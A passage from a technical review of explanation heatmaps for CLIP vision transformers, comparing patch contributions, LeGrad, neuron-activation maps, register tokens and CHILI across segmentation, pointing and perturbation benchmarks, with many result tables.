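| Contributions, third from last | 25.5 / 60.9 / 0.132 | 32.9 / 60.9 / 0.180 |
| Contributions, second from last | 37.0 / 62.7 / 0.215 | 42.8 / 64.9 / 0.257 |
| Contributions, last layer | 43.1 / 65.7 / 0.275 | 47.1 / 68.9 / 0.287 |

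The last layer did best on every measure. On ViT-B/16, the scores rose steadily over the last four layers, with the largest jump between the fourth-from-last and third-from-last layers. On ViT-L/14, contributions from the fourth-from-last layer already located objects well, and region accuracy then dipped slightly before rising again.

Region accuracy is the clearest evidence that the contributions depend on the text. The last-layer contributions on ViT-B/16 were right 43.1% of the time, while guessing among COCO's 80 object categories would be right about 1% of the time. Contributions that marked whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the text, couldn't reach that accuracy.

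The pointing scores are harder to interpret. The last layer's contributions score higher than its values mostly because of the class token's attention weights. Those weights don't depend on the text, so part of the advantage may come from a general preference for prominent objects. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the patch with the most attention falls inside the box, which would show how much of the advantage comes from that preference.

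Pointing scores can also be too low. If a photo shows two dogs and the test scores each dog's box separately, even a perfect map fails on one of them, because the highest-scoring patch for "dog" can be inside only one box. Conversely, a map can pass by getting one patch right, because the test considers only the map's maximum and not its spread, a limitation *Grad-ECLIP* notes. The inside–outside gap partly makes up for this because it uses every patch.

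The probe therefore shows that the information passed from the patches to the class token is specific to the text as well as localized. It doesn't show whether patch contributions work better than gradient methods, because it didn't test a gradient method directly. But in the last layer, under the simplifying assumptions used earlier, a patch's contribution equals its attention weight times the gradient, so the best row in the table is also a result for gradient-weighted attention without clipping.

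### Why the final patch tokens do badly

Liu and colleagues traced a drop in pointing accuracy on ViT-B/16, from 48.9% to 19.2%, to the last layer's residual connection. The drop was larger on ViT-L/14, from 55.5% to 13.8%. In both models, after the residual was added back, the patch tokens located objects only slightly better than they had on entering the layer (15.7% and 12.2%). Region accuracy on ViT-B/16 also fell, from 35.7% to 15.1%.

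An earlier experiment points to the same step. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used different parts of the last layer of ViT-B/16 to segment COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels materials such as grass and sky. The attention output alone had an mIoU of 11.6, the residual alone had 0.01, and their sum, which the encoder normally passes on, had 4.4.

Lan and colleagues found that a few entries of CLIP's residual vectors become very large in the later layers, which makes the vectors of different patches point in similar directions. DINO's vectors don't show this pattern. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's focus on whole images during training.

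If the large entries were identical in every patch, they wouldn't change which patch matches a text best, so the damage must come from how they vary between patches. For example, a 5% variation in an entry of 100 is 5, which can easily hide an attention output of 1.

Patch-contribution heatmaps avoid this problem because they measure what each patch contributes to the class token, without adding the patch's own residual vector. That vector still affects the heatmaps indirectly, since the last layer computes its values and attention weights from it.

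### From contributions to segments

A map can pick out the right object without outlining it. When Liu and colleagues labeled each patch with the class that had the highest last-layer contribution, ViT-B/16 averaged 25.6 mIoU over five segmentation benchmarks, compared with 11.9 for the final patch tokens.

The last layer's values did just as well, at 26.3, despite their poor pointing score. This makes sense because, within one head, an attention weight multiplies a patch's response to every text by the same number. It can change which patch responds most strongly to "dog", but not which text a patch matches best. When several heads are summed, the weights can affect both. The attention weights therefore help mainly with finding a named object, and less with naming what is at a given position.

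Labelling every patch separately also produces ragged segments, because neighbouring patches on the same object may receive different labels. TraceCLIP, the segmentation method that Liu and colleagues built on these findings, therefore combines the values of patches that look alike, but limits this between regions that the contributions confidently assign to different classes. Averaged over groups of benchmarks, it beat the best earlier training-free methods by 1.3 to 4.5 points of mIoU.

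Most of the improvement over the plain labels came from combining similar patches, which scored 37.5 on ViT-B/16 without using the contributions. Using the contributions to limit how patches were combined raised the score to 39.8. Neither a raw patch-contribution heatmap nor LeGrad groups similar patches, so a low segmentation score for either can reflect a lack of smoothing more than a failure to find the object.

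### Small objects

Small objects are hard to locate because they cover few patches. An object that fills 1% of the image covers about two of the 196 patches in ViT-B/16.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PCLM*, tested several text-based methods on 5,047 image-class pairs in which the class covered less than 5% of the image. They included LeGrad and Grad-CAM but not patch contributions, so their study doesn't compare the two families either. They measured average precision, so the results do show how gradient methods perform without a threshold. A random ranking would score below about 5%.

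The comparison also covers three other methods. CLIP Surgery changes the attention step and removes redundant parts of the features. gScoreCAM combines gradients with the model's responses to masked images. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduced CCI, which groups similar patches into clusters, blocks attention to one cluster at a time, and measures how much the score drops.

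| Method | PASCAL VOC | COCO | ADE20K | Oxford-IIIT Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM | 8.24 | 4.86 | 3.37 | 5.49 |
| CCI | 11.57 | 5.61 | 3.71 | 47.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.84 | 18.90 | 19.13 | 13.50 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 35.88 | 22.46 | 20.88 | 73.05 |
| CLIP Surgery | 37.06 | 26.01 | 22.41 | 63.20 |
| LeGrad | 43.00 | 27.77 | 24.46 | 81.83 |

LeGrad did best on all four datasets when each method processed the whole image once. This is good evidence that its maps rank pixels well and that its success on OpenImages wasn't due only to the threshold. The results may understate how well LeGrad can perform, since Ye and colleagues used only the last two layers.

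The margins are much smaller than on OpenImages, however. LeGrad scored more than five times as high as Grad-CAM on OpenImages with ViT-B/16, but only 1.3 to 1.8 times as high on the three collections of varied scenes here (VOC, COCO and ADE20K). The images and the versions of CLIP also differ, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the metric, but the drop is consistent with the fixed threshold having exaggerated the gaps.

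Competing objects and cluttered backgrounds seem to hinder LeGrad more than small object size alone. LeGrad scored 81.83 on Pets, where each photo shows a single cat or dog, but 27.77 on COCO, even though the same 5% size limit applied to all the datasets. The exact Pets figure is uncertain because only 76 photos met that limit, but the gap is large.

CCI probably scored low because its clusters were larger than the targets. Ye and colleagues used seven clusters per image, an average of 28 patches each, while their targets covered fewer than 10 patches. All the patches in a cluster receive the same score, so a small boat may get the same score as a large area of water.

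Enlarging parts of the image gives a small object more patches. Ye and colleagues cut each image into nine overlapping windows, enlarged and encoded each one separately, and averaged the maps. On VOC, this raised CLIP Surgery's score from 37.06 to 50.76 but lowered LeGrad's from 43.00 to 34.17. LeGrad's score probably fell because it rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, which makes the brightest patch in a window without the object as bright as the brightest patch in a window with it. Applying the same rescaling to Ye and colleagues' own method lowered its VOC score from 63.99 to 46.16. Patch contributions don't need this rescaling and might gain more from the windows, but this is untested.

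The paper's own method, PCLM, scored highest on all four datasets, but it finds the object from five example images with masks, not from a text. It compares each patch with the average features of the object in those examples, then subtracts the patch's similarity to the average background. Without the subtraction, average precision on VOC fell from 63.99 to 36.20. Subtracting a reference can therefore change the ranking of the patches as well as the mask. If subtracting the average heatmap has a similar effect on patch contributions, omitting that step could lower even their threshold-free scores in cluttered scenes.

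## What the direct sum leaves out

The patch-contribution heatmap counts only direct effects, so it misses how earlier layers change what later layers do. It can also put a contribution in the wrong place, because attention mixes information between tokens. Some heads respond to an object's surroundings, so they can brighten patches outside the object.

### Neurons that act through later attention

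Each MLP contains thousands of units called neurons. At every token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the token. The ablations showed that the MLPs' direct effects hardly vary between images, so neurons must influence CLIP's output mostly through later layers.

In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues followed one such route. A neuron writes to a token, and later attention heads read that token and carry the result to the class token. They call this the neuron's second-order effect. To calculate it, they take the formula for a head's contribution and replace the whole token with the part that the neuron wrote:

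$$\phi_n^{l}(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N}p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

Here $p_i^{l,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ at token $i$, and $w^{l,n}$ is the vector the neuron adds. Only the activations and the attention weights depend on the image.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured these effects in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 by replacing them with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell most when they replaced the effects of neurons in layers 8 to 10, which feed the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images, and its effect stayed close to a single direction in the embedding space, so the researchers could describe it with a short list of texts.

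Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One matched "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". To test whether such descriptions reflect CLIP's behaviour, Gandelsman and colleagues used the neurons' second-order effects to find words linked to a wrong class, then had an image generator combine those words with the right object. CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures made this way for deer, compared with 6.3 when the words came from the neurons' indirect effects and 0.3 when they came from random neurons. On four other pairs of classes, the second-order words fooled CLIP only 5.3 to 8.0 times in 100. The descriptions therefore capture something CLIP uses, but most of the pictures didn't fool it.

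### Maps built from neuron activations

To make a heatmap for a text, Gandelsman and colleagues select the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest absolute inner product with the text embedding. They average these neurons' activations at each patch, rescale the result to between 0 and 1, and apply a threshold of 0.5. On ImageNet-Segmentation, these maps did slightly better than patch contributions from the same model.

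| Map, ViT-B-32 | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contribution | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Neuron activations | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |

Published scores for the patch-contribution heatmap vary by more than these differences. Gandelsman and colleagues also show example photos in which patch contributions highlight an object's distinctive parts and the neuron maps cover more of it.

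The formulas suggest that the neuron maps do better mainly because they leave out the attention weights, not because they restore effects missing from the direct sum. A token entering a layer is the sum of everything that earlier layers added to it, including the neurons' vectors. When the patch-contribution heatmap measures what a head took from patch $i$, it therefore already includes the second-order effects of all the neurons at that patch.

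Suppose a neuron that responds to fur has an activation of 2 on the dog's muzzle, 1.8 on its back and 0 on the lawn. If the class token's attention weights for these patches are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and each unit that reaches the class token adds 1 to the "dog" score, the neuron adds 0.8, 0.18 and 0 to the patch-contribution heatmap. After rescaling, a threshold of 0.5 marks only the muzzle. On the activation map, the same threshold marks the muzzle and the back. The activation map outlines the dog better, but it doesn't show how much of the neuron's activity reached the output.

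The direct sum leaves out other effects of neurons. A neuron can change which patches later heads attend to, by changing their queries and keys, and it can change the activations of later neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues left both effects out of the second-order analysis too, so the neuron maps also omit them. Gradient-weighted relevancy includes such effects, but only for small changes.

### Self-repair

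A more direct way to find out what a neuron does is to remove it and see how the output changes. This can understate the neuron's role because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Suppose neuron A adds 0.5 to the "dog" score, while neuron B adds 0.1 when A is active and 0.5 when it isn't. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5, even though A had contributed 0.5.

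Gandelsman and colleagues compared two interventions on all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B-32. When they replaced the activations with averages and recomputed the later layers, CLIP classified 52.3% of ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects in the final sum, without recomputing the later layers, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair.

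The first figure reflects how well CLIP performs without layer 9, while the second reflects how much information the layer carried in the normal run. The same distinction applies to patches. If someone covers the dog's muzzle, CLIP may rely more on the ears, and the score may hardly change even though the muzzle had contributed a lot.

### Combining neuron and head maps

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) combines both kinds of map in a version of CLIP that uses ResNet, a convolutional network, instead of a vision transformer. Only the last layer of this encoder uses attention. That layer pools a grid of features into the image embedding, so the embedding is a sum over positions, heads and neurons.

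For each class name, they selected 20,000 of roughly 147,000 neuron–head pairs. They multiplied each neuron's activation map by its head's patch-contribution map and summed the products, so a patch had to be bright in both maps to score highly. They tested this on PASCAL Context, a set of photos with labels for both objects and their surroundings.

| Map, CLIP-ResNet | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Neurons only | 16.5 |
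| Heads only | 24.7 |
| Neurons multiplied by heads | 26.2 |

Most of the performance came from the heads' patch contributions, and the neurons added 1.5 points. On their own, the neuron maps did much worse than the head maps, although they did better on ImageNet-Segmentation. One likely reason is that PASCAL Context photos contain several classes. In one of Bu and Gandelsman's examples, the neuron map for "dog" highlights a cat, an error that can't show up in a photo with only a dog. But the encoder and the scoring also differ between the two datasets' results, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having several objects.

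The combined maps beat MaskCLIP, an earlier segmentation method, which scored 22.8 with the same ResNet model. They scored far below SC-CLIP, another method, which reached 40.1 with ViT-B/16. The result supports using neuron activations to refine patch contributions, but not to replace them.

### What a late token represents

A heatmap places each token's contribution over the patch where that token started. If earlier layers have moved information about a dog into the token for a patch showing lawn, and an attention head uses that information, the heatmap highlights the lawn. The contribution is calculated correctly, but the information came from the pixels showing the dog.

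Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, showed that the tokens themselves can be misleading. They compared late patch tokens directly with the text for the object's class, using ImageNet photos with object outlines. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the object's patches had a higher average score than the background in only 2.0% of images. The figure was between 1.5% and 22.5% for all the other contrastive image-text models they tested, and 98.4% for an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier.

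Tokens with no information about location would give a figure near 50%, so 2.0% means that CLIP's tokens distinguish the object from the background, but with the sign reversed. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a small one-layer transformer can implement the same optimal classification rule with infinitely many sets of weights. Depending on the weights, the object's tokens match the class better or worse than the background does. Correct classification therefore doesn't guarantee that a token resembles the text describing what its patch shows.

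This result doesn't directly undermine patch-contribution heatmaps, which measure what the heads extract from each token. These contributions have to add up to nearly the whole embedding, which CLIP's training aligns with text. But training constrains only the total, so two encoders could produce the same embedding while drawing the evidence for "dog" from different positions.

Liu and colleagues offer the best reply to the mixing objection. They found that the last layer's contributions point to the named object far more often than the final patch tokens do. In their example images, contributions are diffuse in the fourth-from-last layer and concentrate on the object towards the last. The last layer does best, whereas it should do worst if mixing steadily destroyed information about location. This shows that much of the evidence stays near the object, but a particular bright patch outside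 the object may still not reflect the pixels beneath it.

### High-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) describes high-norm patch tokens that carry especially little information about their own pixels. These tokens tend to appear in uniform areas such as plain background. The class token attends strongly to them, so they show up in attention maps as bright spots away from the object.

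In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) measured what these tokens contain by training linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2. Classifiers given a high-norm token labelled 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image, where the object often is. A high-norm token on a patch of sky can therefore hold more information about the whole photo than an ordinary token on the object.

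Jiang and colleagues also showed that high-norm tokens lose their local content. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written another object's name on it. The writing caused CLIP to misclassify the object in 50.5% of about 1,000 such photos. When Jiang and colleagues made the tokens over the writing high-norm, without changing the pixels, the rate fell to 7.5%. Covering the writing in the image lowered it to 7.6%.

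Only a few neurons create the high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, these tokens appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that layer have consistently high activations on them. Raising the activations of such neurons at a chosen position moves the high norm there.

The same technique can move the high norms out of the patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues had done this by training models with extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. Jiang and colleagues instead add one extra token to an already trained model, copy the neurons' highest activations to it, and set those neurons' activations to zero in every other token. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy doesn't change. If they set the activations to zero without adding the token, accuracy drops by about 20%, so CLIP needs high-norm tokens, but they don't have to be patch tokens.

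### What removing high-norm tokens does to a map

Jiang and colleagues tested the last layer's attention maps from OpenCLIP on ImageNet-Segmentation.

| Raw attention, OpenCLIP | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| With a register added at test time | 74.2 | 40.0 | 82.1 |

The extra token raised mAP by 2.9 points, so it improved the ranking of the patches. The mIoU scores aren't comparable with those in earlier tables. The mean of the foreground and background IoU can't be lower than half the pixel accuracy, or 38.0 for the original model. The reported mIoU is lower than that, so Jiang and colleagues must have calculated at least one of the two metrics differently.

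These maps show attention weights, so the benefit may not extend to patch contributions. A high-norm token with a large attention weight still contributes little if the head extracts almost nothing from it. Jiang and colleagues cite a suggestion by Darcet and colleagues that this happens in OpenCLIP, where the high-norm part seems to lie in directions that the value matrices map to zero.

An experiment on finding objects without labels gives this suggestion some support. On PASCAL VOC 2007, adding a register at test time raised DINOv2's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, but OpenCLIP's only from 30.8% to 30.9%. Jiang and colleagues observed that OpenCLIP's value vectors already contained little of the background noise. If so, a patch-contribution heatmap should have fewer bright spots than an attention map from the same model.

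*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) shows that high-norm tokens still affect CLIP's output in the late layers. When they were masked in the final layers of ViT-L/14, the first image returned for a COCO caption was correct 37.47% of the time, up from 35.33%. The tokens may have been adding noise to the embedding. Masking could also have improved the search by giving the other patches more weight, since attention weights sum to one, even if the masked tokens had contributed nothing.

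*Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) replaces these tokens with their neighbours in the second-to-last layer, and reports that replacing them in earlier layers lowers performance. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that CLIP uses the tokens in its computation.

The only direct result here for maps that include patch contributions comes from the ResNet version of CLIP. Bu and Gandelsman found that editing similar neurons raised mIoU by 0.36 points when they used 100 neuron–head pairs. With more pairs, the gain became negligible or turned into a loss. None of these experiments compared a vision transformer's patch-contribution heatmap before and after adding a register, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

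### Scores for concepts that aren't in the image

Even if every token still represented its own image patch, a heatmap could highlight the wrong place because the score depends on context. Kazmierczak and colleagues studied this in concept bottleneck models, which score an image for concepts such as "wing" or "tail", often with CLIP, and then use those scores to choose a class.

Their probe uses a concept that belongs to one class but not another, such as "tail" for tiger cats and gondolas. They compared CLIP's average score for "tail" across images of cats with a visible tail, cats without one, and gondolas. They tested about ten such combinations in each of three datasets.

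| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of cases in which images without the concept scored higher on average than images of the same class with it. On ImageNet, whether the concept was visible changed the score by only 0.17 points, while changing the class lowered it by more than 4. CLIP's score for "tail" therefore depends much more on whether the photo shows a cat than on whether it shows a tail.

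The exact failure rates are uncertain. They are based on comparisons of group averages, not single images, and with about ten combinations, a rate of 40% may mean four reversals. Kazmierczak and colleagues also note that the images without the concept include more close-ups, which may have raised their scores. An automatic detector located the concepts in the bird images, so some "absent" concepts may have been visible. Still, the small gap between the first two groups appears in all three datasets.

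A patch-contribution heatmap can't correct a mistakenly high score. If CLIP gives "tail" a high score in a photo without a tail, and patches supplied much of that score, some of them have to be bright, and the user may take the brightest one for a tail.

### Separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues' remedy, CHILI, changes the patch-contribution heatmap in two steps. First, it applies a median filter to each head's map, replacing each patch's value with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it. A patch at 1.0 surrounded by patches at 0.1 becomes 0.1. This removes isolated spots like those a high-norm token could produce, but it can also erase an object that covers only one or two patches.

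Second, CHILI gives each head a weight based on how well its maps match known outlines. For images with concept masks, it marks the patches above the filtered map's mean and computes their IoU with the mask. The weight is the average

$$w_{l,h}=\mathbb{E}\left[1-e^{-\kappa\,\mathrm{IoU}}\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant chosen in advance. A head whose maps never overlap the masks gets a weight of 0, and the weight rises as the overlap improves. CHILI multiplies each head's filtered map by $w_{l,h}$ to get its object part and by $1-w_{l,h}$ to get its context part, and then adds up each part over all heads.

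In the worked example, head 1 contributed 0.8, 0.1 and 0 to the "dog" map for the muzzle, back and lawn, and head 2 contributed 0, 0.1 and 0.4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and no median filter, the object map would be 0.64, 0.10 and 0.08, and the context map would be 0.16, 0.10 and 0.32. In the object map, the lawn drops from half the muzzle's brightness to an eighth. A head's weight is the same for every image, so the method works poorly for a head that responds to objects in some photos and to backgrounds in others.

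CHILI improved every localization score that Kazmierczak and colleagues report, for whole objects and for their parts.

| Target and map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object, patch contribution | 76.78 | 57.14 | 82.89 |
| Whole object, CHILI | 78.79 | 60.22 | 84.86 |
| Object part, patch contribution | 70.86 | 46.17 | 87.65 |
| Object part, CHILI | 71.76 | 47.74 | 88.38 |

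CHILI learned its head weights from object masks and the other methods used none, so the comparison is uneven. Attention and gradient methods might also improve if researchers used masks to choose their heads or layers. CHILI has too few weights to memorize individual outlines, but they are fitted to the same kind of overlap that the test measures. Kazmierczak and colleagues also don't report separate results for the median filter and the weights, so some of the 3.1-point rise in mIoU could come from smoothing alone, which would help even if no head responded to context.

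They also tested whether the object part of the score detects a concept better than the full CLIP score does. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image of the same class without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Part removed by the median filter | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
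| CHILI's object part | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI does better on all three datasets but is still wrong about four times in ten or more. Kazmierczak and colleagues take the second row as a sign that high-norm tokens hold information that isn't tied to a location and makes false detections more likely. The numbers are weak evidence for this, because scores so close to 0.5 carry little information about the concept, and the median filter also removes isolated bright patches that have nothing to do with high-norm tokens.

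Building concept bottleneck models from the object part alone lowered classification accuracy by 0.33 points on MonumAI, 0.75 on ImageNet and 0.15 on CUB, so the context had helped a little. Even if removing the context gives a better outline of the object, that doesn't settle whether a faithful map should show it.

In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç and colleagues (2026) edit the text's embedding, instead of changing the heads, before computing a map. They do this to reduce the highlighting of related content that comes from similarities between texts. Subtracting the average class embedding, as Gandelsman and colleagues do, is a simpler edit of the same kind. Neither edit needs weights for individual heads, but both produce a map for the edited embedding, not for the text the user entered.

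## Whether better overlap means a more faithful explanation

An object mask shows where the object is, but not which parts of the image the model used. A heatmap that outlines objects better than another may therefore not explain the model better.

### When the background decides the answer

The Waterbirds experiment is the best support for this objection. Gandelsman and colleagues picked the location heads by hand, using the heads' TextSpan descriptions, then averaged those heads' direct contributions. The table shows ViT-L-14's accuracy for each combination of bird and background.

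| Bird and background | Unchanged | Location heads averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed for birds on their usual background, so CLIP could recognize them without these heads. When the background didn't match the bird, the heads made CLIP more likely to choose the answer that matched the background.

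Suppose CLIP labels a landbird on water as a waterbird. In the difference map for "waterbird" minus "landbird", the water patches might add up to 0.7 and the bird patches to −0.5, for a total of 0.2. A faithful map would be bright on the water and negative on the bird, so its bright area would not overlap the bird's outline. A map that highlighted exactly the bird would get a perfect overlap score, even though the bird patches counted against the "waterbird" label.

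The experiment has some limits as evidence about heatmaps. Averaging ten random heads also raised the worst group's accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so not all of the 25-point gain is due to the choice of heads. The worst group's accuracy rose less in the other models, from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B-16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H-14. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged each head's whole contribution, whichever patches it came from. The background clearly affected the output, but some information about it may have reached the class token through tokens positioned on the bird.

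Defenders of overlap scores can reply that most test photos aren't like this, and the last row of the table supports them. With the location heads averaged, CLIP still recognized 94.9% of landbirds on land, so the bird was usually enough. If a model relies on the object, a map that ranks lawn above dog is probably wrong, and overlap is reasonable evidence of faithfulness. But a mask can't show whether the model relied on the object in a given photo. Researchers have to change the photo or the model to find out.

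### How perturbation tests work

In a perturbation test, the experimenter removes patches from the photo in order of their heatmap ranking and measures how the model's accuracy changes. The positive test removes the most important patches first, and accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good. The negative test removes the least important patches first, and with a good map, accuracy should stay high for as long as possible.

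Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy and the experimenter measures it again after removing 30%, 60% and 90% of each image.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, most important first | Accuracy, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 20% | 65% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |

The score is the area under the accuracy curve. Dividing this area by the width of the curve gives the average accuracy, which is 20% for the positive test and about 53% for the negative one. If the map ranked the patches at random, both tests would give about the same score, so the gap between the scores measures how informative the ranking is.

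These tests need no object masks, and they include indirect effects because the model processes each altered image from the start. Like mAP, they use only the ranking of the patches, so a few very bright patches can't distort the result as they can with a fixed threshold.

### Patch contributions and LeGrad in perturbation tests

Bousselham and colleagues ran both tests on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with four sizes of OpenCLIP, removing up to 90% of each image. They computed each map once for the predicted class and once for the true class. Each cell below gives the two scores in that order. The two scores are identical for raw attention and rollout, because those maps don't depend on the text.

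| Negative test (higher is better) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 44.36 / 44.36 | 40.46 / 40.46 | 49.37 / 49.37 | 38.44 / 38.44 |
| Raw attention | 46.97 / 46.97 | 47.14 / 47.14 | 54.42 / 54.42 | 56.56 / 56.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.01 / 45.26 | 45.24 / 47.08 | 45.26 / 45.48 | 40.06 / 40.98 |
| AttentionCAM | 39.56 / 39.68 | 45.81 / 45.84 | 51.62 / 51.65 | 54.68 / 54.74 |
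| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 47.91 / 49.28 | 49.69 / 50.37 | 56.55 / 56.56 | 57.95 / 58.27 |
| Patch contribution | 50.92 / 52.81 | 53.17 / 54.42 | 60.14 / 61.91 | 63.32 / 64.95 |
| LeGrad | 50.24 / 52.27 | 53.11 / 54.48 | 60.02 / 61.72 | 62.62 / 64.67 |

| Positive test (lower is better) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 23.03 / 23.03 | 29.46 / 29.46 | 32.91 / 32.91 | 48.72 / 48.72 |
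| Raw attention | 20.23 / 20.23 | 23.49 / 23.49 | 29.25 / 29.25 | 31.25 / 31.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.52 / 22.86 | 23.81 / 22.68 | 40.98 / 40.91 | 57.53 / 56.31 |
| AttentionCAM | 34.28 / 34.12 | 31.18 / 31.03 | 36.72 / 36.56 | 39.28 / 39.27 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 18.66 / 17.70 | 20.67 / 20.14 | 26.17 / 26.16 | 29.21 / 28.45 |
| Patch contribution | 15.10 / 14.26 | 16.77 / 16.12 | 20.07 / 19.14 | 21.96 / 21.06 |
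| LeGrad | 15.06 / 13.97 | 15.98 / 15.23 | 19.30 / 18.26 | 21.33 / 20.28 |

Patch contributions scored better in seven of the eight negative comparisons, and LeGrad scored better in all eight positive ones. Every gap was under one point. If we subtract the positive score from the negative one, each method leads on two of the four models with maps for the predicted class. With maps for the true class, LeGrad leads on three of the four, by less than a point each time.

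Bousselham and colleagues describe these results the other way round, calling LeGrad comparable on the positive test and slightly superior on the negative one. They probably swapped the two names, as they did when defining the tests in their supplement. The definitions in the main text fit the numbers.

Both methods did clearly better than the rest. Chefer and colleagues' gradient method came third in every column, between 3.0 and 7.4 points behind patch contributions, and the gap was widest on the largest model. Patch contributions better predicted which patches CLIP did not need, even though they leave out the indirect effects that the gradient method includes.

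Rollout did worse than raw attention in every column. Bousselham and colleagues found the reverse on a vision transformer trained as an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where rollout scored 53.10 in the negative test and raw attention scored 45.55. The segmentation scores showed the same reversal between the classifier and CLIP. On ViT-bigG/14, rollout and Grad-CAM did worse than a random ranking should, since removing the patches they ranked most important hurt accuracy less than removing those they ranked least important.

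### Does overlap predict these results?

The near-tie differs from the OpenImages result, where LeGrad scored about five times as high as patch contributions on ViT-B/16. LeGrad could still be better at telling objects apart, which ImageNet photos barely test. But perturbation scores don't depend on a threshold, so the near-tie fits the earlier explanation that much of the OpenImages gap came from turning maps into masks.

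The overlap metrics also differ in how well they agree with the perturbation results. Bousselham and colleagues report both kinds of score for six methods. By mAP on ImageNet-Segmentation, the methods rank from best to worst as LeGrad, patch contributions, Chefer and colleagues' method, raw attention, rollout and Grad-CAM. The positive test on ViT-B/16, with maps for the true class, gives the same order except that rollout and Grad-CAM swap places. Patch contributions rank last by mIoU, although they came first or second in every perturbation test.

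This supports the defenders of overlap if they measure it by the ranking of the patches. The support is modest because there are only six methods and Bousselham and colleagues apparently copied the older methods' mAP scores from another comparison.

In their results for SigLIP, the method that scored higher on OpenImages was the less faithful one, as measured by the perturbation tests. Grad-CAM scored 6.97 on OpenImages, and Chefer and colleagues' method scored only 1.94. But Chefer and colleagues' method did better on both perturbation tests with true-class maps. It scored 49.13 to Grad-CAM's 44.42 in the negative test, where higher is better, and 21.15 to 33.50 in the positive test, where lower is better.

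### Problems with perturbation tests

Removing a patch means replacing it with something else, and in the wafer experiment by Jia and colleagues, the choice of replacement decided whether rollout or Grad-CAM did better. They used a deletion test, which is a positive test that tracks the model's confidence in its prediction instead of its accuracy, and lower scores are better. With zeros as the replacement, rollout scored 0.22 and Grad-CAM on a ResNet scored 0.49. With blurred pixels, rollout scored 0.69 and Grad-CAM scored 0.56. Zero is a natural choice for wafer images because it already stands for the background, while blurring can leave traces of a small defect. A photo of a dog has no such natural replacement. Bousselham and colleagues say only that they occluded the regions, so a different replacement might change the order of two methods less than a point apart.

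An altered image may also look unlike anything in the training data. When 80% of a photo's patches are blank, CLIP's accuracy on it may reveal little about how CLIP handled the original, but the result still counts towards the area under the curve. Removing a dog exactly along its outline can also leave a dog-shaped hole, which may be evidence for "dog".

A second experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that such effects can be large. They trained four models to tell intact products from defective ones on MVTec AD, a collection of product photos with outlined defects. They compared each model's usual heatmap with one from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the model's confidence. They also ran an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. Each cell gives IoU with the defect, then the deletion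 score, then the insertion score.

| Model and its usual map | Usual map: IoU / deletion / insertion | RISE: IoU / deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.133 / 0.413 / 0.846 | 0.165 / 0.886 / 0.905 |
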